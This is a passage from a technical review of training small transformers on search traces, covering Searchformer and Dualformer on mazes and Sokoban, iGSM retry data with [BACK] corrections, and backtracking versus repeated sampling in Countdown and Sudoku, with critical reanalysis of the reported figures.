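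The Sokoban estimate meets this condition because one move shifts at most one box by one cell. Each puzzle therefore has a minimum number of states that any run of A* must visit. If Searchformer stays above that minimum, it may simply have learned which of several tied states is usually the better choice. That would be a real improvement, because lucky choices in the training traces help on a new puzzle only if they have something in common. But the improvement would be modest, because the A* used for comparison breaks ties at random, while a common rule prefers the state with the smaller estimate. If Searchformer goes below the minimum, it is skipping states that A* has to check, and its plan is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

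Lehnert and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the model with the shortest A* run on each puzzle, but they compared averages. Their appendices also don't show whether the shortened traces are still valid A* runs. The scoring program and the filter in the loop both check only the plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues checked traces from the maze models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained on complete traces, but not from Searchformer. Their program replays each trace and rejects it at the first illegal record, such as one that enters a wall or closes a cell that is not on the frontier. They found that many correct plans came after invalid traces. The program doesn't check that the search always picks the frontier cell with the lowest score, so even a trace that passes may not be a run of A*.

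They also found that training for correct plans can make a model follow the algorithm less closely. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of one of their own maze models from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The error that grew most was closing a cell that was not on the frontier, so that the search resumed from a cell it had never listed. A second model, trained on another type of maze, showed no such decline. Searchformer's filter also doesn't check whether traces are valid, and it favors shorter ones, so its traces may well have become less valid too, but nobody has measured this.

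### Dualformer's four levels of deletion

Su and colleagues wanted one model that could answer either with a search or without one. They took the traces of Lehnert and colleagues and defined four levels of deletion, each of which adds to the one before:

- Level 1 deletes every "close" record.
- Level 2 also deletes the two costs in each remaining record.
- Level 3 also deletes a random 30% of the "create" records.
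- Level 4 deletes the whole trace and leaves only the plan.

Applied to the small maze, with one possible random draw for Level 3, they leave this:

```
Level 1             Level 2       Level 3
create 0 2 c0 c4    create 0 2    create 0 2
create 0 1 c1 c3    create 0 1    create 0 1
create 0 0 c2 c2    create 0 0
create 1 1 c2 c2    create 1 1    create 1 1
create 2 1 c3 c1    create 2 1
create 2 0 c4 c0    create 2 0    create 2 0
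create 2 2 c4 c2    create 2 2    create 2 2
```

Level 1 removes the visit to the dead end and the jump away from it. The dead end stays in the text only as a cell that the search found. In this maze the lucky and unlucky runs become identical, so a model trained only on Level 1 could not tell whether the search had entered the dead end. More of a longer failed branch would stay in the text, because each visit along it creates new cells. Level 2 also removes the scores, which explain why the search left one branch for another. Level 3 deletes records from failed and successful branches alike. In the draw above, it removes the dead end and (2, 1), which lies on the route. No level targets only failed branches, and only Level 4 is certain to remove them all.

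Each time a training example comes up, the program randomly chooses whether and how to shorten its trace, so the model sees the same puzzle in several forms. For mazes, the example keeps its complete trace with probability 0.45, Levels 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/6, and Level 4 has 0.05. For Sokoban, the probabilities are 0.7 for the complete trace and 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 for Levels 1 to 4. Dualformer therefore trains on many complete searches that include dead ends.

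The first token of the answer sets the mode. If the user supplies "create", the model writes a search and then a plan (slow mode). If the user supplies "plan", it writes only the plan (fast mode). If the user supplies neither, the model generates the first token itself (automatic mode).

Dualformer's slow mode found an optimal route in 97.6% of 30×30 mazes under best-of-64 scoring, compared with 93.3% for a model trained only on complete traces. Su and colleagues report that slow mode used 45.5% fewer steps (tokens) than that model, but their listed averages of 854 and 1,538 give a reduction of 44.5%. Fast mode reached 80.0%, compared with 30.0% for a solution-only model. Automatic mode reached 96.6% with 59.9% fewer tokens than the complete-trace model.

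In Dualformer's automatic mode, the share of correct routes that came with a written search rose with the size of the maze and the density of its walls. Su and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model searches more often on hard mazes. The count includes only correct routes, and answers without a written search fail more often on hard mazes.

### Shorter searches or shorter notation?

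Dualformer's 44.5% saving is in trace length, which can fall without the model exploring fewer states. Su and colleagues print one slow-mode trace in full, from a 15×15 maze, and in it the model uses the Level 1 format. It writes 47 "create" records with every cost and estimate correct, and 30 of them are off the final route. A complete log of the same search would also need at least 37 "close" records. Omitting them shortens the text by about 44% without changing the search, and the average saving on mazes of that size was also 44%.

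Su and colleagues provided more evidence with an ablation that stopped the deletions at each level in turn. These figures are all for slow mode.

| Training data | 30×30 tokens | 30×30 optimal | Sokoban tokens | Sokoban optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete traces | 1,538 | 93.3% | 3,600 | 92.9% |
| With Level 1 | 1,183 | 97.5% | 3,000 | 94.2% |
| With Levels 1–2 | 966 | 98.1% | 2,272 | 93.9% |
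| With Levels 1–3 | 759 | 96.8% | 1,638 | 95.5% |
| Dualformer (Levels 1–4) | 854 | 97.6% | 1,482 | 94.5% |
| Complete traces, plus 10% bare solutions | 1,720 | 97.7% | 3,402 | 88.6% |

In the Level 1 maze experiment, half the training examples had no "close" records. If the model wrote the two formats equally often and searched as before, its traces should have become about 22% shorter. They became 20% shorter on 15×15 mazes and 23% shorter on 30×30 mazes, so the missing records alone could explain both reductions. The reductions were larger on the two sizes in between, at 34% and 39%. In Sokoban, only 5% of examples lost their "close" records, which should have shortened the traces by 2.5% at most, but they shrank by 17%. The model may have searched less, or it may have used the short format more often than it appeared in the training data. Counting the "create" records would distinguish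 these explanations, but Su and colleagues report only token counts.

Most of the gain in accuracy on the largest mazes also didn't require deletion. The model in the last row of the table trained only on complete traces and bare solutions. Its slow mode matched Dualformer's, and its fast mode reached 76.9%, close to Dualformer's 80.0%. So most of the jump from 30% to 80% came from learning traces and bare solutions together, which made the model much better at answering without a trace. On these mazes, deletion mainly made traces shorter. It helped more in Sokoban, where slow mode got worse with 10% bare solutions and better with the deletions.

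The Sokoban results also cast doubt on whether the model needs to write out its search. Dualformer's fast mode did at least as well on Sokoban as its slow mode. (The table lists fast mode as solving 94.8% of puzzles and solving 97.3% optimally. The second figure can't exceed the first, so the two are probably swapped.) The paper's best Sokoban result, 98.0%, came from a model that answered without a trace, after training on data in which 60% of the examples were solutions without traces.

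Dualformer's answers were also more varied. Among 64 slow-mode answers to a 30×30 maze, it gave an average of 25.8 different correct routes, compared with 7.6 for the complete-trace model. The 7.6 figure looks doubtful, because the same model found 18.9 on 25×25 mazes and Su and colleagues list exactly 7.60 for 15×15 mazes as well. The difference is clearer in fast mode, where Dualformer found 18.2 routes and the solution-only model found 1.9. Variety helps under best-of-64 because repeating a wrong answer doesn't improve the chance of success. But the count covers only finished routes, so it doesn't show that the model searches or backtracks in more varied ways. The mixture with 10% bare solutions produced even more routes in slow mode, 27.2, without deleting any search records.

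All these results come from puzzles similar to those used in training. Su and colleagues trained a Dualformer on 20×20 mazes with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells. In slow mode it solved every test maze in that range, 72% of those with 60% walls, and none with 10% or 20%. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly and colleagues found a similar failure in a model trained from scratch on complete A* traces. It solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and sometimes generated text until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Its trace lengths tracked A*'s on mazes like those in its training data, but hardly did so on very different ones. A short trace is therefore some evidence of an efficient search on familiar puzzles, but very little evidence of one on unfamiliar puzzles.

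## Retry data in arithmetic word problems

Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University built a dataset that, unlike the Countdown and A* traces, contains wrong steps followed by their corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, describe a program that writes arithmetic word problems. In Part 2.2, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) planted errors in the solutions and trained small transformers on them from scratch. (Tian Ye, the first author of both parts, is not the Ye who trained the solution-only Countdown models in *Beyond Autoregression*.)

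### Word problems with a dependency graph

The dataset is called iGSM, after GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths problems. The "i" stands for infinite, because the program can always write another problem. Reworded and put in a convenient order, one of the easy ones runs:

- Each dance studio holds 17 daypacks.
- Each film studio holds 13 messenger bags.
- The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers.
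- The number of daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than its messenger bags and Central High's film studios added together.
- How many backpacks does Central High have?

The original problem gives the statements in random order and adds two irrelevant ones about another school. It also leaves out the fact that daypacks and messenger bags are both backpacks, which the model has to learn from other problems.

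All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. For example, 17 + 13 gives 7 instead of 30, and no number exceeds 22. The solutions also split long sums into operations on two numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted the arithmetic to be easy so that failures would come from the reasoning.

The reasoning consists of calculating quantities in an order that works. Each problem has a dependency graph, which links every quantity to the quantities needed to calculate it. A quantity is ready once the solution has calculated everything it depends on. In the example, the two fixed numbers are ready at the start, the number of film studios is ready after both of them, and the number of daypacks in each film studio is ready later still.

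Arithmetic word problems have no dead ends, unlike Countdown or Sokoban. A model that calculates a ready quantity it doesn't need wastes a line but can still reach the answer. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity that isn't ready.

The medium problem set has up to 15 operations per problem in training and 23 in testing, and the hard set has up to 21 in training and 32 in testing, so the hardest test problems are longer than any the model has trained on. The model is a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Under the published settings, it trains on about 39 billion tokens of medium problems or 52 billion tokens of hard ones, all freshly generated. A program checks every step of each answer, so an answer with a wrong step is marked wrong even if its final number is right.

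### How the errors get in

Here is the solution to the example in condensed form, with one planted error:

```
Define daypacks per dance studio as a; a = 17.
Define daypacks per film studio as [BACK].
Define messenger bags per film studio as b; b = 13.
Define film studios at Central High as c; c = a + b = 7.
Define daypacks per film studio as d; x = b + c = 20; d = 12 + x = 9.
Define backpacks per film studio as e; e = b + d = 22.
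Define backpacks at Central High as f; f = c * e = 16.
```

The quantity named in the second line depends on *b* and *c*, which don't have values yet. The special token [BACK] cancels the line, and the solution continues with a quantity that can already be computed. Retry data consists of solutions like this one, with deliberately inserted errors that are each corrected immediately.

The planting rule has one setting, the retry rate *p*. Before each step, the program inserts an error with probability *p*, choosing at random among the quantities that are not ready. If it has inserted one, it inserts another with probability *p*, and so on. The expected number of planted errors per step is

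*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Each solution step contains an average of 0.25 planted errors at an error rate of *p* = 0.2 and 1 at *p* = 0.5. A 20-step solution therefore contains about 5 planted errors at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher one.

The inserted error ends before any calculation, so the text never contains a wrong value and nothing later depends on the cancelled line. After [BACK], the model has to make the same choice as one line earlier, with the same quantities calculated, but the text now also records one option that failed.

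### Results at equal training tokens

Ye and colleagues kept the number of training tokens equal, so models with a higher retry rate saw fewer problems, because errors take up tokens. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025, conference version) gives these accuracies for the longest test problems, which have 23 operations in the medium set and 32 in the hard set. Each set has two versions, with the question before or after the statements.

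| Retry rate | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 77.7% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 81.7% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.5, errors hidden from the loss | 94.8% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

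On the hardest medium problems, accuracy rises from 78% to about 94%. If the failures are spread evenly over the 23 operations, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from about 1.1% to about 0.3% per operation. Each figure comes from 4,096 problems, so random variation in the test problems can't explain a gain this large. It might explain some of the smaller differences between neighbouring rates, especially as each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating the answer. Accuracy generally rises with the rate of mistakes in the training data, as Ye and colleagues say, but two of the four columns dip at a rate of 0.4.

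The gain is largest on problems longer than those in training because the model already solved nearly all of the shorter ones without retry data. On medium problems with 15 operations, the longest in the training data, accuracy was 99.1% without retry data and 99.9% with *p* = 0.5.

A model trained to predict every token of retry data also learns to predict the errors. The last row of the table shows the effect of masking the errors, which means dropping the loss terms for the wrong names. The errors stay in the input, so the model still learns to write [BACK] and a correct step after them, but it isn't trained to produce them. Masking made little difference to accuracy, which at *p* = 0.5 averaged 97.7% over all the test sets with masking and 97.5% without.

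Apart from the cancelled lines, correct solutions to ordinary problems of every length also contained almost no unneeded calculations, whatever the retry rate.

### Why the trained model makes few errors

A model that matched the retry rate of its training data at *p* = 0.2 would retry about 5 times in a 20-step solution. The trained model retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on the longest problems. At *p* = 0.5, it retried 2 to 4 times, compared with about 20 at the training data's rate.

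A model trained on data with planted errors can still make few errors because the probability *p* of a wrong quantity at the start of each line is divided among many possible errors. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct choices and eight possible errors. At *p* = 0.5, each correct choice has a probability of 25% and each error about 6%. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always takes the most likely option will choose correctly every time. If it instead picked options in proportion to their probabilities, half its choices would be wrong. The low error count therefore depends on generating answers with little randomness.

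The margin shrinks near the end of the solution because the errors are spread over fewer remaining quantities. If only one of these cannot be computed yet, it gets the whole 50% at *p* = 0.5, which may be why retries become common at that rate. At *p* = 0.2, no single error can have a probability above 20%. According to the conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, a model trained at *p* = 0.5 almost never retries when it generates without randomness.

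Some of the remaining retries may be imitations of planted errors, where the model writes a false start and cancels it because its training data did the same, not because it made a real mistake. Excluding the errors from the loss should remove most such imitations, since the model is then not trained to write false starts. At *p* = 0.5, this reduced the number of retries, and accuracy held up. That result is better evidence that the model corrects its own errors than the retry count alone.

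The model trained without errors fails on 22% of the hardest medium problems, which suggests roughly one fatal mistake for every four problems. The model trained at *p* = 0.2 retries about that often, so retries could account for most of the gain. But training on retry data might also make the model less likely to make such mistakes in the first place, because every planted error is a labelled example of a quantity that isn't ready. Forbidding the [BACK] token during testing would separate the two effects, but Ye and colleagues don't report that experiment.

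### Detecting an error is easier than correcting it

Even a model trained on error-free data carries some information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues detected this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations while the model stays frozen. Their version also slightly adjusts how the model encodes its input. The probe predicts whether a given quantity in the problem can be calculated next.

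The probe was about 99% accurate over all quantities, even in problems with 32 operations. Ye and colleagues put its accuracy at about 60% on the quantities that the model wrongly started to calculate. The detailed figures in Part 2.1 are 65% to 77% for the medium set and 57% to 67% for the hard set.

The two numbers are compatible because most quantities are easy to classify, and the model makes its errors where its internal estimate is unreliable. Catching 60% of real errors with a false alarm rate of about 1% shows that the detector has found a strong signal, since random guessing at that rate would catch only about 1% of errors. The detector still misses 40% of errors, and each missed error ruins a solution.

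Ye and colleagues then used the probe to steer the model, in a procedure they call retry upon regret. After each sentence, the probe checks whether the quantity was ready. If not, the program deletes the sentence and the model generates another with some randomness, up to 10 times per solution. For comparison, they replaced the probe with a perfect detector that looks up the answer in the dependency graph. They also tried beam search, which keeps several partial solutions going at once and favours the likeliest. These are the results for the longest problems, with the question last:

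| Method | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in training, 4 beams | 77.7% | 82.5% |
| Same model, 32 beams | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Same model, retries guided by the probe | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| Same model, perfect detector, up to 10 retries | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| Same model, perfect detector, up to 50 retries | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| Trained on retry data, *p* = 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

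The probe gains about two points on the medium problems and a little more on the hard ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one, and that regenerating at random can't replace correction.

The results on medium problems support their view. Even with perfect detection and 50 attempts, the model falls more than six points short of the one trained on retry data. It presumably keeps proposing the same wrong quantities, or makes errors that a check for readiness doesn't catch. The results on hard problems are less favourable to their view. Perfect detection with 50 attempts does as well there as retry data at *p* = 0.5, although retry data leads by two points when the errors are hidden from the loss. On those problems, random retries corrected errors well, and the errors that the probe missed held the model back. Retry data may therefore help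 largely by improving detection.

### Teaching the skill to a finished model

Many users adapt an existing model instead of training a new one, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to some of them. The rank sets how much those matrices can change. Ye and colleagues took models trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them with LoRA on retry data. For the medium set, they used as many tokens as in the original training.

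Low-rank fine-tuning on retry data didn't work. With *p* = 0.2, accuracy on the hardest medium problems (question last) fell from 78% to 63% at the lowest rank and was 79% at the highest. Hiding the errors from the loss mattered much more here, raising the lowest-rank model's accuracy to 74%. The best result at any setting was 83%, according to the slides for *Physics of Language Models*.

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, did work. After fine-tuning on as many tokens of retry data as it had originally trained on, the model's accuracy on the same problems rose to 88%, compared with 92% for a model trained on retry data from the start. The fine-tuned models averaged slightly higher across all the test sets, 96.9% against 96.2%, but they had trained on twice as many tokens in total. When Ye and colleagues also doubled the training of the models that used retry data from the start,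 the two approaches performed about equally well.

Ye and colleagues recommend putting retry data into pretraining and strongly discourage leaving it to fine-tuning. Their results support a narrower claim, that learning to correct errors requires large changes to the weights. The timing of those changes seems to matter little. It is also unclear whether LoRA failed because of its low rank. They describe their highest rank, 256, as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning, but they applied LoRA only to the embeddings and to two of the matrices in each attention layer. The feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each block of a GPT-2 model, stayed frozen.

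*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters that translates questions into SQL, the database query language. Trained with LoRA on retry data, the model answered at most 50.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 54.7% for a model trained on error-free data. But the second model had all its weights updated, and there is no LoRA model trained on error-free data to compare against, so it is unclear whether LoRA fails at self-correction or at the whole task.

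### Later steps as fake errors

The iGSM program can plant real errors because it has the dependency graph. Ordinary collections of worked solutions don't come with one. Ye and colleagues therefore tested two cheaper methods that don't check whether a quantity is ready:

- Take a quantity from a later step of the same solution, name it early, and cancel it with [BACK].
- Take any quantity from the problem statement that the solution hasn't used yet, and cancel it in the same way.

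The simpler method, which uses later steps, did better than the one that draws on the problem statement. On the hardest medium problems with the question last, it raised accuracy from 78% to 91% at *p* = 0.2, almost matching the 92% for real errors at that rate. The other method reached 87% on those problems but gained only about one percentage point when the question came first.

Both methods sometimes label a correct step as an error. If two quantities are ready at once, the solution has to list one first, and the other may appear earlier as a "mistake". The second method also cancels ready quantities that the answer doesn't need. Ye and colleagues suggest that this could teach the model to avoid unneeded calculations, but their models already did so without it.

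These false labels probably explain why using later steps as fake errors fails at high rates. At *p* = 0.5, accuracy on the same problems dropped to 61%, far below the model trained without errors, whereas real errors gave their best results at that rate. Hiding the fake errors from the loss lowered accuracy further, to 44%. Few later steps remain near the end of a solution, so the same correct quantity keeps appearing with [BACK] after it, and a model trained on such data learns to cancel correct steps. Using the method on real solutions would require a low rate, and how low would depend on how freely the steps can be reordered.

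Raczkowska and colleagues used later steps as fake errors for their SQL model. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning for 9,135 training examples, and a program inserted the errors. With all weights trainable, the share of correct answers rose from 54.7% to 58.7% at a retry rate of *p* = 0.2. All five retry rates from 0.1 to 0.5 beat error-free training overall, but three did worse on the questions labelled challenging, so the benefit is less consistent than in iGSM.

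They also argue that the model really learned to correct itself, because it was less confident in the tokens before [BACK] than in those after it. This is weak evidence, because the fake errors in the training data were picked at random, so no model could predict them confidently, while the step after [BACK] is usually predictable. A model that only imitated the data would show the same pattern. Their probe for wrong steps, which reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on the original model, has a similar limitation. It was used only to separate planted errors from correct steps, never on the model's own errors.

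### The kind of error that iGSM covers

Retry data worked in iGSM under favourable conditions. The planted errors resemble the models' own most common error, which is starting on a quantity too early. Planted errors may not match the models' own errors in other settings, and they worked much less well for Wu and colleagues. Ye and colleagues tested their models on answers the models wrote themselves, with no planted errors, so the gains reflect how the models handle their own mistakes.

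Ye and colleagues found that larger models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading models, also start too early on these problems. They designed iGSM to exclude most other errors. Its small numbers and two-number operations leave little room for miscalculation, which was the main problem in the Countdown traces of Gandhi and colleagues. The problems also need no everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter.

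The timing of the correction is just as restricted, because [BACK] in retry data always comes directly after the wrong name, before the model has calculated anything from it. Suppose the model instead wrote *b* = 15 in the example above and detected the error three lines later. By then *c*, *d* and *e* would be wrong too. To recover, the model would have to find the source of the error, identify which later values depend on it, and calculate those again. A single [BACK] can't express any of this, because it cancels only the line it stands in.

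## Backtracking against repeated guessing in Countdown and Sudoku

A model that has taken a wrong branch can backtrack or start a new answer. Gandhi and colleagues compared Countdown models trained on search traces with models trained only on solutions, allowing each model one output per problem. This favoured the search-trained model because its trace could hold many attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Tian Qin and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The solution-only model then did better in Countdown, while the search-trained model did better in Sudoku.

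### One long trace or many short answers

Qin and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. For Countdown, they ran a depth-first search on 500,000 four-number problems, and it solved 57% of them. A search-trained model with 17 million parameters learned from all 500,000 traces, and a solution-only model of the same size learned from the 285,000 solutions, written in the same format. For Sudoku, they used 2.8 million puzzles and models with 38 million parameters. The solver, which combined depth-first search with seven techniques human players use, solved 98% of the puzzles.

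The test set has 200 new problems per game. The search-trained model writes one trace of up to 4,096 tokens, the most its context can hold. The solution-only model samples many short answers with some randomness, and best-of-n scoring counts a problem as solved if at least one of them is right.

Matching the number of tokens would not make the computation equal, because each new token in a transformer attends to all the earlier ones, so later tokens cost more. Qin and colleagues estimate the cost of generating *T* tokens, in each layer of the network, as

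*cT* + *dT*(*T* + 1)/2

where *c* is the fixed cost of passing one token through the layer's weights and *d* is the width of the model. In the 17-million-parameter model, *c* is about 2.2 million and *d* is 512. Suppose a short answer takes 256 tokens. Sixteen such answers contain as many tokens as one full trace, but for the price of that trace the solution-only model can draw about 23. The true number is nearer 29, because attention performs two multiplications for each pair of tokens and the formula counts one. Correcting this would help the solution-only model in both games.

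### Opposite results in the two games

In Countdown, the solution-only model was more accurate than the search-trained model at every computation budget. Its accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time the computation doubled, while the search-trained model gained less and less from longer traces. With its full 4,096 tokens, the search-trained model solved 102 of the 200 problems.

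In Sudoku, the search-trained model was ahead, although its lead shrank at the largest budgets. With 200 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a small gap at any one budget could be due to chance. But in each game, the same kind of model was ahead at all four model sizes that Qin and colleagues tried.

One of their Sudoku traces, shortened here, shows what the search-trained model has to copy. Each bracketed pair gives a cell's row and column, counted from zero.

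```
(4,4)=6 (8,2)=5 ...                        five forced cells in all
GUESS  (0,1) from [1,6]: 1
GUESS  (0,4) from [3,9]: 3                 the mistake
GUESS  (0,6) from [6,8]: 6
       ... more than 30 further cells ...
NO_CANDIDATE (3,2)                         dead end
REVERT (0,6)
GUESS  (0,6) from [6,8]: 8
       ... more than 30 further cells ...
NO_CANDIDATE (3,2)                         dead end again
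NO_CANDIDATE (0,6)                         no option left
REVERT (0,4)
GUESS  (0,4) from [3,9]: 9
       ... the remaining cells, all correct
```

The wrong digit is the 3 in cell (0,4). Depth-first search returns to the latest guess first, so it tries both options for (0,6) before it changes the 3. After each REVERT line, the model has to ignore every cell it filled since the guess it is undoing, even though those cells are still in its context. The solution-only model trains on the same trace with the guesses and failed branches removed.

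### Copying a poor search order

The first reason that Qin and colleagues give for the Countdown result is that the search-trained model learns the solver's bad habits along with its good ones. One of their printed traces has the target 16 and the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22. The solver starts well with 96−78=18, which leaves 11, 22 and 18. The order of its next moves matches the distance rule described earlier, which adds up how far each remaining number is from the target. By that rule, three moves survive pruning:

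| Move | Numbers left | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22−11=11 | 18, 11 | 7 | gives 7 or 29, fails |
| 18−11=7 | 22, 7 | 15 | gives 15 or 29, fails |
| 22/11=2 | 18, 2 | 16 | 18−2=16, solved |

The solver tries the right move last, after two moves that fail. The right move's score of 16 equals the limit set by the target, so the solver would have pruned it and missed this solution if the score had been one higher. A model trained to predict such traces learns to try the two failing moves first.

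To measure the copying, Qin and colleagues counted mistakes on the problems each model solved. For the solver and the search-trained model, a mistake is a completed calculation that misses the target. For the solution-only model, they counted how many answers it had to sample to solve each problem. The search-trained model tended to make many mistakes on the problems where the solver did. The solution-only model solved most of its problems in fewer than ten attempts, far better than chance. Even if ten of a problem's 1,152 possible sequences were correct, ten random guesses would find one only about 8% of the time.

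They also compared which problems each model could solve within a fixed number of mistakes, using the Jaccard index (the number of problems that both solve, divided by the number that at least one solves). The search-trained model overlapped heavily with depth-first search and the solution-only model overlapped little. This low overlap is weaker evidence of a different strategy than the counts of mistakes are, because the index is also low when one method solves far fewer problems than the other. If one method solves 120 problems within ten mistakes and the other solves 40, the index can't exceed one third, even if the first method solves everything the second does.

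If the solver's strategy is the problem, better traces should help. Qin and colleagues found no single strategy that clearly beat depth-first search, so they trained another model on traces from a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies. This model did better than the original and was nearly as accurate as the strategies themselves, but it still did not beat the solution-only model.

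A mixture may also be hard for a model to use well. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on a mixture of depth-first and breadth-first Countdown traces. On many problems, the models used almost only one of the two methods, however many attempts they made. Suppose one method solves a given problem in 10% of attempts and the other never does. A model that picks one method at random and uses it for 20 attempts will solve the problem about 44% of the time. A model that makes ten attempts with each method will solve it about 65% of the time. Training a separate model for each method and splitting the attempts evenly between them raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts by up to 8 percentage points, and by up to 20 percentage points on problems chosen so that only one method worked.

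Qin and colleagues' results for models with 3, 17, 38 and 144 million parameters fit the same explanation. In Countdown, larger solution-only models did better, but larger search-trained models did not. The 17-million-parameter search-trained model was already close to its solver's 57% success rate, so a larger model had little to gain from imitating the solver. In Sudoku, the solver almost always succeeds and both kinds of model improved with size, which suggests that the search-trained models were limited by their own capacity rather than by the solver.

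### Leaving the last step unwritten

Their second explanation is that full traces make the model write out calculations it could do silently. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained a model on depth-first traces that skip the last search step. In the example above, the last step combines the final two numbers, 18 and 11. The original model has to write that 18−11 is 7 and 18+11 is 29, and that neither is 16. The model trained on the shortened traces has to judge, without writing these lines, whether 18 and 11 can make 16.

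The skipped-step model nearly matched the solution-only model, which stayed ahead at larger budgets. The skipped-step model solved 124 of the 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original search-trained model. According to Qin and colleagues' table, it solved 83 of the problems the original solved, missed the other 19, and solved 41 that the original missed. This contradicts their statement that it solves a superset of the original's problems. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, since a split of 41 to 19 would be rare if the two models were equally good.

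The reason the shorter traces helped is less clear. The model may have learned to recognise hopeless pairs of numbers before exploring them, as Qin and colleagues suggest, or it may simply have fitted more of the search into 4,096 tokens. Comparing the two models after equal numbers of explored branches would separate these explanations, but the paper compares them at equal computation. In either case, the model kept its ability to backtrack, because the shortened traces leave out only the final calculation in each failed branch.

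### Depth of the search tree

Neither explanation accounts for Sudoku, where the search-trained model does better despite long, fully written traces. Qin and colleagues attribute this to Sudoku's greater search depth, since their boards have 50 to 60 empty cells, while a four-number Countdown game takes three steps.

Repeated guessing becomes less efficient as problems get deeper because every step of an answer has to be right. Suppose a solution-only model solves one Countdown problem in 30% of its attempts. If it has to solve two in a row within one answer, its success rate falls to 9%, and the expected number of attempts rises from about 3 to 11. A model that can backtrack keeps its solution to the first problem while it works on the second, so its search only doubles in length.

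Qin and colleagues tested the idea with almost exactly this game. In stacked Countdown, the player gets eight numbers. The first four must make the fifth, and the last four must then make the final target. This doubles the depth of the search without the much larger width of a single eight-number game. The solution-only model's lead shrank sharply, and at some budgets the search-trained model did better. The researchers also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells on each board. The search-trained model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but there was no clear trend at 17 million.

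Depth has a much stronger effect in a graph task. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find which of two places a starting point connects to. The route passes a series of junctions, each with a short path, a longer path and a dead end. With five junctions, a model trained on depth-first traces found a valid route every time. A model trained only on shortest routes never did when it always chose the most likely token. It couldn't distinguish the paths in advance, and choosing at random among unvisited neighbours gives the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(*d*−1)) for *d* junctions, or about once in 768 tries for five. Each extra junction multiplies the number of attempts needed by four.

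The short answers in that task are blind guesses, whereas in Countdown the numbers and the target give the solution-only model a good deal of information about which moves are promising. Repeated guessing therefore seems to work when the model guesses well and needs few correct guesses in a row.

By that measure, Sudoku may be shallower than its 50 to 60 empty cells suggest. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a model with 42 million parameters from scratch on puzzles much like those of Qin and colleagues. When trained on depth-first traces, it solved 98.9% of the puzzles. An earlier model trained on traces without mistakes solved about 67%, but it had trained only on puzzles that need no guessing. They then tried a method without backtracking, in which the model fills in the forced cells,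 makes one guess, and fills in what follows from it. If that fails, it starts again with no memory of the attempt. Trained only on guesses that had worked, this model solved 99.8% of the puzzles, with a median of 1.5 guesses. It did so well because in almost all of the puzzles, one well-chosen guess is enough for simple rules to finish the board.

Giannoulis and colleagues did not equalise computation, so their result doesn't overturn the Sudoku comparison, but it suggests another reason why the solution-only model lost. They applied randomness at the guess, whereas Qin and colleagues applied it to the whole answer, including forced cells. If that caused an error in 1% of cells, more than 40% of 55-cell answers would contain a mistake. Repeated guessing might have done much better in Sudoku if the model had chosen randomly only where the puzzle requires a guess.

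Pretrained models also seem to need different amounts of backtracking for different games. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models on traces with a fixed number of backtracks and then applied reinforcement learning. One backtrack worked best for Countdown across three models, while five or ten worked best for Sudoku, depending on the model. The Sudoku results are erratic, however. The smallest Qwen model solved 28.9% of puzzles after training with five backtracks and none after training with one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than evidence that five is best.

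*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one long reasoning trace with eight short attempts for a large pretrained model writing code, and likewise found that neither was consistently better. The long trace was 1.3 points better on one benchmark, the short attempts were 1.3 points better on another, and the two were almost equal on a third.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

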